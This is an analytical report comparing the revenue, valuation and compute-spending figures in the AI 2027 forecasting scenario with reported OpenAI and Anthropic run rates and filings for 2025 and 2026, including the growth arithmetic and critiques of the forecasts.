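# Revenue and Compute Spending in the AI 2027 Scenario Compared with Reported Figures for 2025 and 2026

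## The AI 2027 scenario and the money terms it uses

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a month-by-month story of how artificial intelligence could overtake human ability within three years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds ever larger data centres and uses its own models to speed up AI research. China steals one of those models in February 2027, and OpenBrain's AI automates coding in March. If the company races on rather than slowing down, its AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027, meaning much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

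Most of the scenario's figures for money and hardware come from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement that is older than much of the plot. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team did most of the compute forecasting early and then carried the results over into the scenario. He said the team could adjust those numbers a little without disturbing the story, whereas moving the arrival of powerful AI by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. The plot therefore depends fairly loosely on the spending figures, and a real lab could miss OpenBrain's spending by a few billion dollars in a given year without making the rest of the story incoherent.

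AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls revenues and valuations "decent indicators of the real-world value that AI is providing". The project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the leading developer's revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding.

### What the authors meant by 2027

The title of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* can be misread as a median forecast. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 was its modal year at the time of publication and that its medians were "somewhat longer". The modal year is the single year in which it thought powerful AI was most likely to arrive, and the median is the date by which it gave a 50 per cent chance of that having happened. The median is later than the mode because powerful AI could arrive decades after the most likely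 year but cannot arrive before the present.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team started writing but moved later during the work, which is why Alexander subtitled his launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later after April 2025, then moved their dates for coding automation earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

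The AI 2027 scenario is on the faster side of what its team expected, so a real company that lags somewhat behind OpenBrain would be roughly in line with the team's median forecasts. A company that matched OpenBrain's revenue on time would be more surprising. In reply to a critic, the team also conceded that OpenBrain's 2027 revenue would be a poor median forecast. They defend the figure only on the condition that AI abilities advance as fast as they do in the scenario.

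The AI Futures Project describes its forecast through 2026 as "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and benchmark scores. It made those trends steeper in 2027, when the scenario's AIs begin to speed up AI research substantially, but it acknowledges that the progress from research engineer to superhuman could be up to about five times slower or faster than depicted.

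Dean labels his supplement's section on costs and revenues "uncertain but informed", as he does his work on chip production. But he warns in his summary that the financial section depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the chip-production section does. The 2025 and 2026 figures are therefore a reasonable test of the authors' forecasting, while the 2027 figures are closer to a statement of what they think very capable AI would earn and cost.

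### Which company OpenBrain stands for

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind it. Its authors have described OpenBrain's revenue as roughly the highest among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI business, xAI and others. The match is only rough because the company with the most capable AI might not have the highest sales. For a conglomerate, only the AI business counts. If Google or Meta took the lead, Dean would treat its AI work as if it were a separate company and exclude advertising income.

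In practice, the calculations draw heavily on OpenAI's accounts. Dean starts his revenue line from OpenAI's sales in 2023 and 2024, and when he divides up the world's chips for 2027, he assumes that OpenAI is the leader, though he calls that an illustration. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with parts of the scenario, projects OpenAI's own revenue in *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025). Readers could easily get the impression that *AI 2027* contains a forecast for OpenAI.

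AI 2027 forecasts figures for whichever company is ahead, which it calls OpenBrain. If one lab has annualised revenue of $30 billion and a second has $40 billion, the right comparison for OpenBrain is $40 billion, because the first lab is not the leader and the $70 billion total describes the industry. Once a rival has overtaken OpenAI, grading the scenario on OpenAI's figure alone is, if anything, harsh, because the leader's figure is higher. Revenue, valuation and computing power should also all come from the same lab, since OpenBrain is a single company with a single budget, and combining the highest figure for each measure from different labs would describe a company that does not exist.

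### Revenue and valuation

Annual revenue is what a company books over a full calendar year. OpenAI's was $3.7 billion in 2024, according to FutureSearch.

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate, takes a recent short period and scales it up to a year, usually one month times twelve. A company that takes in $1 billion in March has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in January. FutureSearch estimated OpenAI's run rate in early 2025 at $7 billion, nearly double what the company had booked over the whole of 2024. Both numbers can be right. (FutureSearch writes "ARR", for annual recurring revenue, which in this setting amounts to much the same thing.)

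Press reports often blur annualised revenue and revenue for the year. Fortune (2026) reported a statement by OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that annualised revenue "topped $20 billion in 2025", up from about $6 billion a year earlier. This means that OpenAI's revenue reached a pace of about $1.7 billion a month at some point in 2025. The pace was slower in earlier months, so total revenue for the year was well below $20 billion.

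The gap between run rate and annual revenue depends on growth. If a run rate grows at a constant percentage rate from *a* at the start of a year to *b* at the end, the revenue booked during that year is (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The closing run rate is about 65 per cent above the year's revenue for a company that triples its run rate, but only about 2.5 per cent above it for a company growing by 5 per cent. Because AI labs grow quickly, comparing one lab's run rate with another's annual revenue can make the first look larger when it is not.

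A valuation is the price of a whole company, as implied by a funding round, a share sale or the stock market. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. A valuation is calculated from the price of the shares sold and is not income. For example, if an investor paid $5 billion for 1 per cent of OpenAI, the whole company would be valued at $500 billion.

### Chips and spending

Most of the hardware figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the AI computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard in 2024. Dean converts other chips by processing speed, so 100,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, count as 250,000 H100e. He leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Processing speed matters most for training a model, but running a finished model is often limited more by how fast the chip can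 read its memory. Dean puts the B200 at only 2.2 H100s on that measure.

Compute cost is what a lab spends in a year on computing power, rented or owned. In Dean's breakdown of how OpenBrain uses its chips, the company runs an average of 1 million H100e during 2025 at a cost of $12.5 billion, or $12,500 per H100e for the year.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a year's spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. A company that buys $40 billion of chips in 2026 counts all $40 billion as capex that year, even if it runs them for four years, about the working life Dean assumes. Labs rent much of their computing power, so most of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. When OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Microsoft's capex and OpenAI's compute cost cover the same machines, so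 adding them together counts the machines twice.

The remaining term, the cost of ownership of active compute, causes the most trouble. It is the total cost of all the AI hardware in use at a given moment, whenever its owners bought it. Dean's tables allow a rough reconstruction of the global figure. Multiplying each year's chip output by that year's cost per H100e gives $100 billion for 2023, $200 billion for 2024, $275 billion for 2025 and $500 billion for 2026, a total of just under $1.1 trillion. The scenario's side panel for late 2026 gives $1 trillion, so AI 2027 presumably calculates it in a similar way.

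The $1 trillion figure appears under the heading "Global AI capex", with "cost of ownership of active compute" underneath. OpenBrain's $200 billion is in the same panel under "capital expenditure". Readers who rely on these headings will mistakenly compare several years of accumulated hardware with one year of hyperscaler spending and conclude that actual spending is far behind the scenario. The yearly figure to use for 2026 is Dean's $600 billion.

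### The headline figures

The yearly flows and chip count below come from Dean. The run rates for 2025 and 2026 and the valuations for June 2025 and 2026 are those AI Futures Project used when grading the scenario, and the 2027 run rate comes from FutureSearch. The 2026 hardware stocks in dollars come from the side panel. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the $1 trillion valuation that OpenBrain reaches during 2025 and the $100 billion figure for that year's hardware, which is what OpenBrain's data-centre network has cost up to late 2025.

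| Measure | Kind | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain annual revenue | Yearly flow | $14B | $45B (side panel: $35B) | $140B |
| OpenBrain annualised revenue | Run rate | $18B (end of year) | $55B | $100B (mid-year) |
| OpenBrain valuation | Stock | $500B (June), then $1T | $2.5T | – |
| OpenBrain compute cost | Yearly flow | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Cost of ownership of OpenBrain's active compute | Stock | $100B (late in year) | $200B | – |
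| World spending on AI data centres | Yearly flow | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Cost of ownership of the world's active AI compute | Stock | – | $1T | – |
| World stock of AI chips | Stock | 18M H100e | 40M H100e | 100M H100e |

The $1 trillion in the 2026 column covers everything in use that year, whereas the $1 trillion in the 2027 column is a single year's spending on data centres.

OpenBrain's 2026 revenue is $35 billion in the panel but $45 billion in Dean's figures, which make the forecast look more demanding. If OpenBrain's run rate rose steadily from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $55 billion at the end of 2026, the formula above gives about $33 billion of booked revenue, close to the panel's figure. To book $45 billion from the same starting point, OpenBrain would need a run rate of roughly $90 billion by December 2026, and Dean himself expects only about $50 billion by then. The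 gap is smaller for 2025. A steady rise from OpenAI's actual run rate of about $6 billion to $18 billion would bring in about $11 billion, while the table lists $14 billion. A real company could therefore match the run rates and still miss Dean's annual figures, which depend on the growth rates he assumed.

There are also two sets of figures for compute cost. The $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion in the table are from Dean's financial projections. His breakdown of chip use has $12.5 billion for 2025, $30 billion for 2026 and $120 billion for 2027 (the sum of four quarterly figures).

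## How the scenario derives its revenue path

### From $4 billion to $140 billion

Dean starts from OpenAI's revenue, which was $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. He assumes that OpenBrain's revenue keeps growing exponentially through 2027, but at a slightly lower rate each year.

| Year | Annual revenue | Growth on the year before | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1B | – | – |
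| 2024 | $4B | 300% | 4.0 |
| 2025 | $14B | 250% | 3.5 |
| 2026 | $45B | 221% | 3.2 |
| 2027 | $140B | 211% | 3.1 |

The growth rates appear to be judgements rather than the output of a formula, and the 2027 figure is sensitive to them. Revenue would reach $256 billion in 2027 if it kept quadrupling each year after 2024, but $108 billion if it tripled each year instead. The 2024 starting figure is also rounded up. OpenAI's revenue that year was closer to $3.7 billion, which would grow to about $130 billion by 2027 at the scenario's rates.

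Dean expects growth to hold up because of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He thinks they will attract high-paying subscribers for products such as "drop in remote workers", meaning AI that a company could put to work much as it would a remote employee. Sales would shift from chatbot users towards corporate customers.

Dean's estimates of how many chips the leading company has, and what share of them serves customers, give a rough idea of when this shift has to happen. Dividing revenue by the number of chips serving customers gives about $47,000 per H100e in 2025, $40,000 in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027. Through 2026, OpenBrain's revenue grows because it has more chips serving customers. In 2027 the number of those chips grows by only about 60 per cent, but revenue triples because revenue per chip nearly doubles. That makes sense if OpenBrain has begun to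 sell something close to an employee. The 2027 figure therefore depends on AI abilities in a way that the earlier figures do not.

In AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 to keep its new model, Agent-2, internal, and still has not released it by May. Until July, customers can buy only Agent-1 and its cheaper version. AI 2027 compares Agent-1 to a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. If remote workers drive the 2027 revenue growth, most of that growth has to come in the second half of the year.

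### FutureSearch's route to $100 billion

Dean also summarises separate work by FutureSearch on how OpenBrain could reach annualised revenue of $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue. It then worked out what kinds of agent might appeal to customers and what they might pay.

The company histories also appear in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026*, a forecast written in May 2025. Microsoft took 28 years to increase its revenue a hundredfold, Amazon 18, Google 14, Facebook 11 (though the dates given for Facebook are 12 years apart) and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, 6. FutureSearch calculates that the time has fallen by roughly 40 per cent per decade and forecasts that OpenAI will take 4 years, from 2023 to 2027. That would mean multiplying revenue by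 about 3.2 every year, which is nearly the same growth rate as Dean reaches from quite different evidence.

Four years is slightly faster than that trend implies. If the time needed to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion falls by 40 per cent per decade, a company that reached $1 billion in 2023 would need about 4.4 years, extrapolating from ByteDance, or 5.2 years, extrapolating from Microsoft. At the 5.2-year pace, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 a year and reach $100 billion in 2028.

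A more serious weakness is that the list includes only companies that reached $100 billion. Many companies reach $1 billion in sales and never come close to that. The list is some evidence of how fast the most successful AI company could grow, but very little evidence of how likely any particular company is to grow that fast.

The second part of the exercise, who would pay and how much, is easier to follow in FutureSearch's forecast for OpenAI. FutureSearch estimated that OpenAI's run rate was $8 billion in March 2025, mostly from subscriptions. Its median forecast for mid-2027 was $39 billion, made up roughly as follows:

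- **Consumer subscriptions:** 62 million paying subscribers, up from 15.5 million in January 2025. The other lines leave about $21 billion for this one, or $29 per subscriber per month.
- **Business subscriptions:** $9 billion. OpenAI had more than 2 million business users in February 2025, up from 150,000 in January 2024.
- **API:** $5 billion from developers who pay to use OpenAI's models inside their own software.
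- **Agents:** $3.7 billion, most of it from 1.1 million people paying $200 a month for assistants that do research under human supervision. FutureSearch assumed no sales of AI software engineers or AI researchers by that date.

The $100 billion case requires far more revenue from agents. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critical essay from April 2025, puts agents' expected share of revenue at 60 per cent, or $60 billion a year. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI was considering monthly prices of $2,000 for a basic agent, $10,000 for a software development agent and $20,000 for a "PhD-level" research agent. At those prices, $60 billion would pay for 2.5 million basic agents, 500,000 software development agents or 250,000 research agents for a year.

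These customer numbers seem plausible. About 125,000 people were already paying for ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, although they brought in only about $300 million a year. The assumed price is harder to justify, because a company might pay $10,000 a month for an AI that replaces a software engineer, but not for one that an engineer has to supervise all day.

FutureSearch considered $100 billion unlikely for OpenAI. Its 80 per cent interval for mid-2027 ran from $11 billion to $70 billion, leaving a 10 per cent chance of more than $70 billion and a smaller chance of $100 billion. The odds should be somewhat better for OpenBrain, which represents whichever company is ahead. But even $70 billion required agents that could start to replace people in customer service, software engineering and research. At the low end, FutureSearch imagined that OpenAI would face competition from Microsoft,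 departing staff and a shortage of data centres, and that its revenue would peak in 2026 and possibly fall by 2027.

FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was more sceptical still in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, an interview from soon after the scenario came out. He agreed that reaching $100 billion in four years was consistent with the historical trend, but thought it would take "monopolistic dominance". He doubted that tens of millions of people would keep paying $20 a month for ChatGPT when free rivals were as good, and he called the API market a race to the bottom on price. He therefore saw agents as the only credible source of very large revenue. His 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's 2027 revenue was then about $10 billion to $90 billion, and he leaned towards the lower end.

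Schwarz described one way a lab might achieve that kind of dominance. It could automate enough of its own research to work three or ten times faster, then use that advantage to automate still more and end up years ahead of its competitors. This is roughly the plot of *AI 2027*, so the $100 billion figure and the story support each other. Anyone who doubts the research speed-up has little reason to accept the revenue figure based on FutureSearch's original argument.

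FutureSearch has since raised its forecast. In June 2026, its median for OpenAI's run rate in mid-2027 was $42 billion, barely higher than a year before. By November, FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) gave a median of $95 billion, with a 10 per cent chance of less than $64 billion and a 10 per cent chance of more than $145 billion. OpenAI's actual run rate had roughly doubled between the spring and the end of September.

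The November forecast does not depend on OpenAI dominating its rivals, either. FutureSearch gives OpenAI only a 26 per cent chance of releasing, by mid-2027, a model that leads most major benchmarks for four weeks in a row. It expects OpenAI to come close to $100 billion while competing with several labs of similar ability. Schwarz's earlier view therefore looks wrong, and so does the idea that only a company with a lead like the one in the scenario could reach $100 billion.

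### A gap of about three months

Dean gives $45 billion for 2026, which is $10 billion more than the scenario's side panel shows, and neither figure comes with an explanation of the difference. The run rates that AI Futures Project used to grade the scenario fit the panel better.

If OpenBrain's run rate climbs steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over 2026, or by about 9.8 per cent a month, the company books

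(55 − 18) / ln(55/18) = 37 / 1.117 ≈ $33 billion.

OpenBrain would book about $5 billion, $7 billion, $9 billion and $12 billion in the four quarters. Even if the run rate rose by the same dollar amount each month, the total for the year would be only $36.5 billion. For OpenBrain to book $45 billion with the same starting and ending run rates, most of the growth would have to come in the first few months of the year.

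The $45 billion does not fit Dean's forecast of a $50 billion run rate by the end of 2026 either. A company growing steadily towards that run rate would need to start January at about $40 billion to book $45 billion over the year. But Dean puts its revenue for all of 2025 at just $14 billion, and a business that triples every year could not produce both 2026 figures.

The run rates used in the grading do fit FutureSearch's figure. A run rate that starts at $18 billion in December 2025 and slightly more than triples each year passes through about $55 billion in December 2026 and $100 billion in mid-2027. There are, in effect, two revenue paths in the scenario's materials:

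| Year | Annual revenue in Dean's table | Annual revenue implied by the run rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14B | about $11B |
| 2026 | $45B | about $33B |
| 2027 | $140B | about $106B |

The 2025 figure in the last column assumes steady growth from OpenAI's run rate of $6 billion at the end of 2024. The 2027 figure assumes that growth in the first half of the year continues through December.

Dean's figures are about a third higher than the side panel's in each year. A business that triples annually grows by about a third every three months, so his path is about three months ahead. Nobody could forecast revenue years in advance to within three months, so the discrepancy counts little against the scenario. It matters mainly for grading the forecasts, because a company that booked $40 billion in 2026 would exceed the side panel's figure but fall short of Dean's.

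The difference matters more for 2027. If OpenBrain's run rate is $55 billion at the start of the year and $100 billion at the middle, it books about $38 billion in the first half. To reach Dean's $140 billion, it must book $102 billion in the second half, which would take a run rate of roughly $365 billion by December. The release of Agent-3-mini in July could conceivably cause such a boom, but it would be much more unusual than the steady tripling in the rest of the figures.

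### The objections of April 2025

Critics challenged the revenue path within weeks of publication. One complaint was that Dean had drawn a trend through two data points, both from a single company. A defender of the forecast conceded that there were only about two years of useful data, but noted that each year contained more than one observation. Several observations from the same two years can show that revenue was growing quickly, but not how long the growth will last. Schwarz, whose company had made a similar extrapolation, told Gradient Flow that it gave "only a crude baseline".

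The trend has held up better than expected for one based on so little data. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripling in 2024, more than quadrupling in 2025 and growing by another 3.5 times by August 2026. Because this figure combines two companies, it cannot be compared directly with Dean's table, which covers only the leading company. It is still evidence against his assumption that growth would gradually slow, which was meant to be the cautious part of the forecast.

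The longest exchange was about whether revenue of $140 billion in 2027 was believable. *Comments on “AI 2027”* pointed out that OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. A company looking for investors has an incentive to be optimistic about its sales, so a forecast that passes that level two years earlier than the company's own needs a good argument.

OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025, according to FutureSearch, slightly below Dean's $14 billion. But OpenAI was reportedly projecting a run rate of $44 billion for 2027, less than half of the $100 billion in FutureSearch's scenario for OpenBrain. The two forecasts diverge when the scenario's AI starts to do the work of employees.

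OpenAI's own forecast was a weak standard for calling the scenario implausible, because the company's projections changed. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes how Altman, the company's chief executive, hinted in November 2025 that revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027. That figure was much closer to the scenario's, and he gave it within seven months of the objection, though his hint is not evidence that OpenAI will reach it. In February 2026, Fortune reported a projection of more than $280 billion for 2030.

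Dean mainly answered the essay by saying that the $140 billion figure assumes the scenario's AI abilities and is not a median forecast. He considered it "potentially on the conservative side" if agents are that capable and reliable. He compared it with existing businesses that bring in around $100 billion a year, such as the Microsoft division that sells Office, and could easily imagine very capable agents generating as much revenue.

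He also objected to treating the number as a forecast for OpenAI, which FutureSearch had used only as an example of a leader.

The essayist replied that even granting the scenario's AI abilities, its revenue was implausible. The disagreement was over how quickly better AI leads to sales. OpenBrain is only three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and corporate contracts worth six figures or more often take longer than that to close. The people who buy software for a large company often do not use it themselves, find it hard to judge and prefer a supplier that nobody will blame them for choosing. A lab with the best agent could therefore lose its lead before most customers had signed.

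Dean thought that a lead of that length would still win OpenBrain a significant share of the market, and that the company did not need a monopoly.

Subscriber numbers were also disputed. FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, but the actual number was 20 million. It had based its high growth forecast partly on a jump in free users between December 2024 and February 2025, and web traffic had since declined. Dean replied that the exact breakdown mattered less than the broad argument that price multiplied by subscribers could plausibly reach $100 billion.

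He is right about the arithmetic. Seven million missing subscribers at $20 a month come to about $1.7 billion a year, which is small next to $100 billion. The critic's reply was harder to dismiss. He replied that consumer subscriptions were the only part of the forecast that anyone could check in April 2025, and that FutureSearch had overestimated them. If the estimates for agents, which had almost no sales history, were equally optimistic, the error there could be very large.

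Corporate sales since then partly support both FutureSearch and its critic. OpenAI did not get the near-monopoly that the critic thought FutureSearch was assuming. FutureSearch puts OpenAI's share of business spending on AI at 27 to 29 per cent in early 2026, down from about 50 per cent in 2023. But slow corporate buyers have held back sales less than the critic feared, and by November 2026 OpenAI was earning more from businesses than from consumers.

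## Reported OpenAI and Anthropic revenue against that path

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a revenue run rate of $18 billion at the end of 2025, $55 billion at the end of 2026 and $100 billion in the middle of 2027. To compare real labs with the scenario in the months between, this section assumes steady growth of roughly 10 per cent a month from one figure to the next, starting from OpenAI's $6 billion at the end of 2024.

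Take the middle of 2026. Under steady percentage growth, the value halfway between two dates is their geometric mean, so OpenBrain's run rate at the end of June is

√(18 × 55) = √990 ≈ $31 billion.

The ordinary average, $36.5 billion, would be too high because a business growing at a steady percentage rate adds more dollars in the second half of the year than in the first.

OpenAI's run rate at the end of June 2026 was also about $31 billion. This estimate assumes steady growth to the $50 billion run rate OpenAI reported for the end of September, with $10 billion of revenue booked in between. Anthropic's run rate at the end of June was about $57 billion, if it grew steadily between the figures for May and July. OpenAI was therefore almost exactly on the scenario's curve, and Anthropic was about 80 per cent above it.

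### The reported figures

Before October 2026, Anthropic had "published run-rates and nothing else about its income statement", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In the table below, Anthropic's run rates from the end of 2025 to May 2026 come from company announcements collected by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. The figure for the start of 2025 is from AllMind, and the one for July 2025 is from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

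Better data became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Anthropic added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for that quarter was $16.96 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 2026 accounts are unaudited. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 from the same filing.

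EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a later figure for Anthropic's run rate, $81 billion on 31 October. The Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that this was $10 billion more than a month before, which makes the September figure about $71 billion.

OpenAI's numbers come from executives' statements and from people who have seen what it tells investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue for the second and third quarters of 2026 and its run rate at the end of September. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report by The Information that puts OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion. This matches Dina's figures, since second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion after 18 per cent growth implies $5.7 billion in the first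 quarter. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's run rates for August 2025 and August 2026 and Anthropic's for July 2026.

OpenAI's revenue for 2025 is the least certain entry. Press reports put it at about $13 billion, which is easy to confuse with OpenAI's run rate in August 2025, also $13 billion. Steady growth between its run rates for the end of 2024, August 2025 and the end of 2025 would give revenue of about $12 billion for the year, so the reported figure is about the right size.

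| Date or period | Company | Booked revenue | Run rate | OpenBrain, same measure | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | – | about $1B | $6B | Company statement |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | – | $8B | $8B | Outside estimate (FutureSearch) |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | – | $4B | $11B | Press report |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | – | $13B | $12B | Outside analysis |
| Full year 2025 | OpenAI | about $13B | – | $11B | Press reports |
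| Full year 2025 | Anthropic | $4.6B | – | $11B | Stock-market filing |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI | – | over $20B | $18B | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | – | about $9B | $18B | Company statement |
| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic | – | $14B | $20B | Company statement |
| First quarter 2026 | OpenAI | $5.7B | – | $5.2B | Press report |
| First quarter 2026 | Anthropic | $4.7B | – | $5.2B | Stock-market filing |
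| 6 April 2026 | Anthropic | – | over $30B | $24B | Company statement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | – | over $47B | $27B | Company statement |
| Second quarter 2026 | OpenAI | $6.7B | – | $6.9B | Press report |
| Second quarter 2026 | Anthropic | $11.6B | – | $6.9B | Stock-market filing |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | – | $65B | $35B | Press report |
| Late August 2026 | OpenAI | – | over $40B | $37B | Press report |
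| Third quarter 2026 | OpenAI | $10B | – | $9.1B | Press report |
| Third quarter 2026 | Anthropic | $17.0B | – | $9.1B | Stock-market filing |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | – | $50B | $42B | Press report |
| 30 September 2026 | Anthropic | – | about $71B | $42B | Stock-market filing |
| 31 October 2026 | Anthropic | – | about $81B | $46B | Stock-market filing |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | – | $50B | $50B | Press report |

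The OpenBrain column gives either booked revenue or a run rate, matching the type of figure given for the company. All of its entries follow the curve, so its 2025 figure is $11 billion rather than the $14 billion in Dean's table.

### OpenAI alone

OpenAI's revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2026 was within about 10 per cent of what the curve implies. Its run rate was about a month ahead of OpenBrain's at the end of 2025 and two months ahead at the end of September 2026.

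By the end of November OpenAI had lost that lead, because its run rate had not changed in two months. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that customers had not increased their spending and that the company's newest model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed. Revenue was 20 per cent below OpenAI's hopes, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Forlini (2026) covers the same story in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing quickly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the end of December, OpenAI will be a month behind the scenario.

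OpenAI booked about $22.4 billion in the first nine months of the year. A fourth quarter at a steady $50 billion annual run rate would add $12.5 billion, for a full-year total of about $35 billion. That matches the figure in the scenario's side panel but is $10 billion below the scenario figure in Dean's table.

### Anthropic alone

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than OpenBrain's does in the scenario. Anthropic began 2026 with half of OpenBrain's run rate, caught up around the middle of March and reached nearly twice OpenBrain's level by the end of July. OpenBrain does not reach Anthropic's July run rate until late February 2027, almost seven months later.

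The lead then narrowed between the end of July and the end of September, as Anthropic's run rate rose by about 4.5 per cent a month, less than half of OpenBrain's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a temporary decline in the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. He writes that users disliked several Opus releases, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the run rate rose by 14 per cent in October. At the end of that month Anthropic was about six months ahead of the scenario.

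Anthropic was also the first lab to pass a run rate of $55 billion, the scenario's figure for December 2026. Its run rate was over $47 billion in May and $65 billion at the end of July. If growth was steady from the middle of May, it crossed $55 billion in the second half of June. The quarterly accounts support a similar date. Annualized revenue was $46 billion in the second quarter and $68 billion in the third, and a steady rise between the midpoints of those quarters would pass $55 billion in late June. OpenAI had not reached that level by its own accounting by the end of November.

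Anthropic's booked revenue for 2026 will be well above both of the scenario's figures. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months and would have passed the side panel's $35 billion in early October. If its run rate stayed flat at $81 billion after October, it passed Dean's $45 billion in late November and will end the year at about $53 billion.

### When the leader changes

OpenBrain represents the leading company, so the comparison should switch from OpenAI to Anthropic during 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in booked revenue in the second quarter. Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's slightly earlier, probably in late March. OpenAI's revenue averaged an annual rate of $23 billion in the first quarter and $27 billion in the second, and Anthropic announced on 6 April that its run rate had passed $30 billion.

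The choice of company makes a large difference to the verdict:

| Series | Run rate at end of 2025 | Latest run rate | Growth | Position against the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | $20B | $50B (end of November) | 2.5 times | On schedule |
| Anthropic alone | $9B | $81B (end of October) | 9 times | 7½ months behind, then 6 months ahead |
| Larger of the two | $20B | $81B (end of October) | 4 times | 1 month ahead, then 6 months ahead |
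| OpenBrain | $18B | $55B (end of December) | 3.1 times | – |

Dean extrapolated from OpenAI's sales and forecast them very well, but the forecast was too low for the leading company. Any forecast of the leader's sales based on one company's trend carries this risk, because a boom at a competitor can push the highest figure above that trend.

With half a dozen labs competing, one of them was fairly likely to have an exceptional year. Judging the industry by Anthropic, the lab that did, therefore exaggerates how fast the industry is growing. Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue together is a partial check, since money that moves from one to the other cancels out. Their combined run rate went from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to about $121 billion at the end of September 2026, a fourfold rise, while OpenBrain's grows by only 2.3 times over the same nine months. So picking the winner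 afterwards explains only part of the overshoot.

The leader's annual revenue figure should come from one company's full year, though combining OpenAI's first quarter with Anthropic's later quarters would raise the 2026 figure by only about $1 billion.

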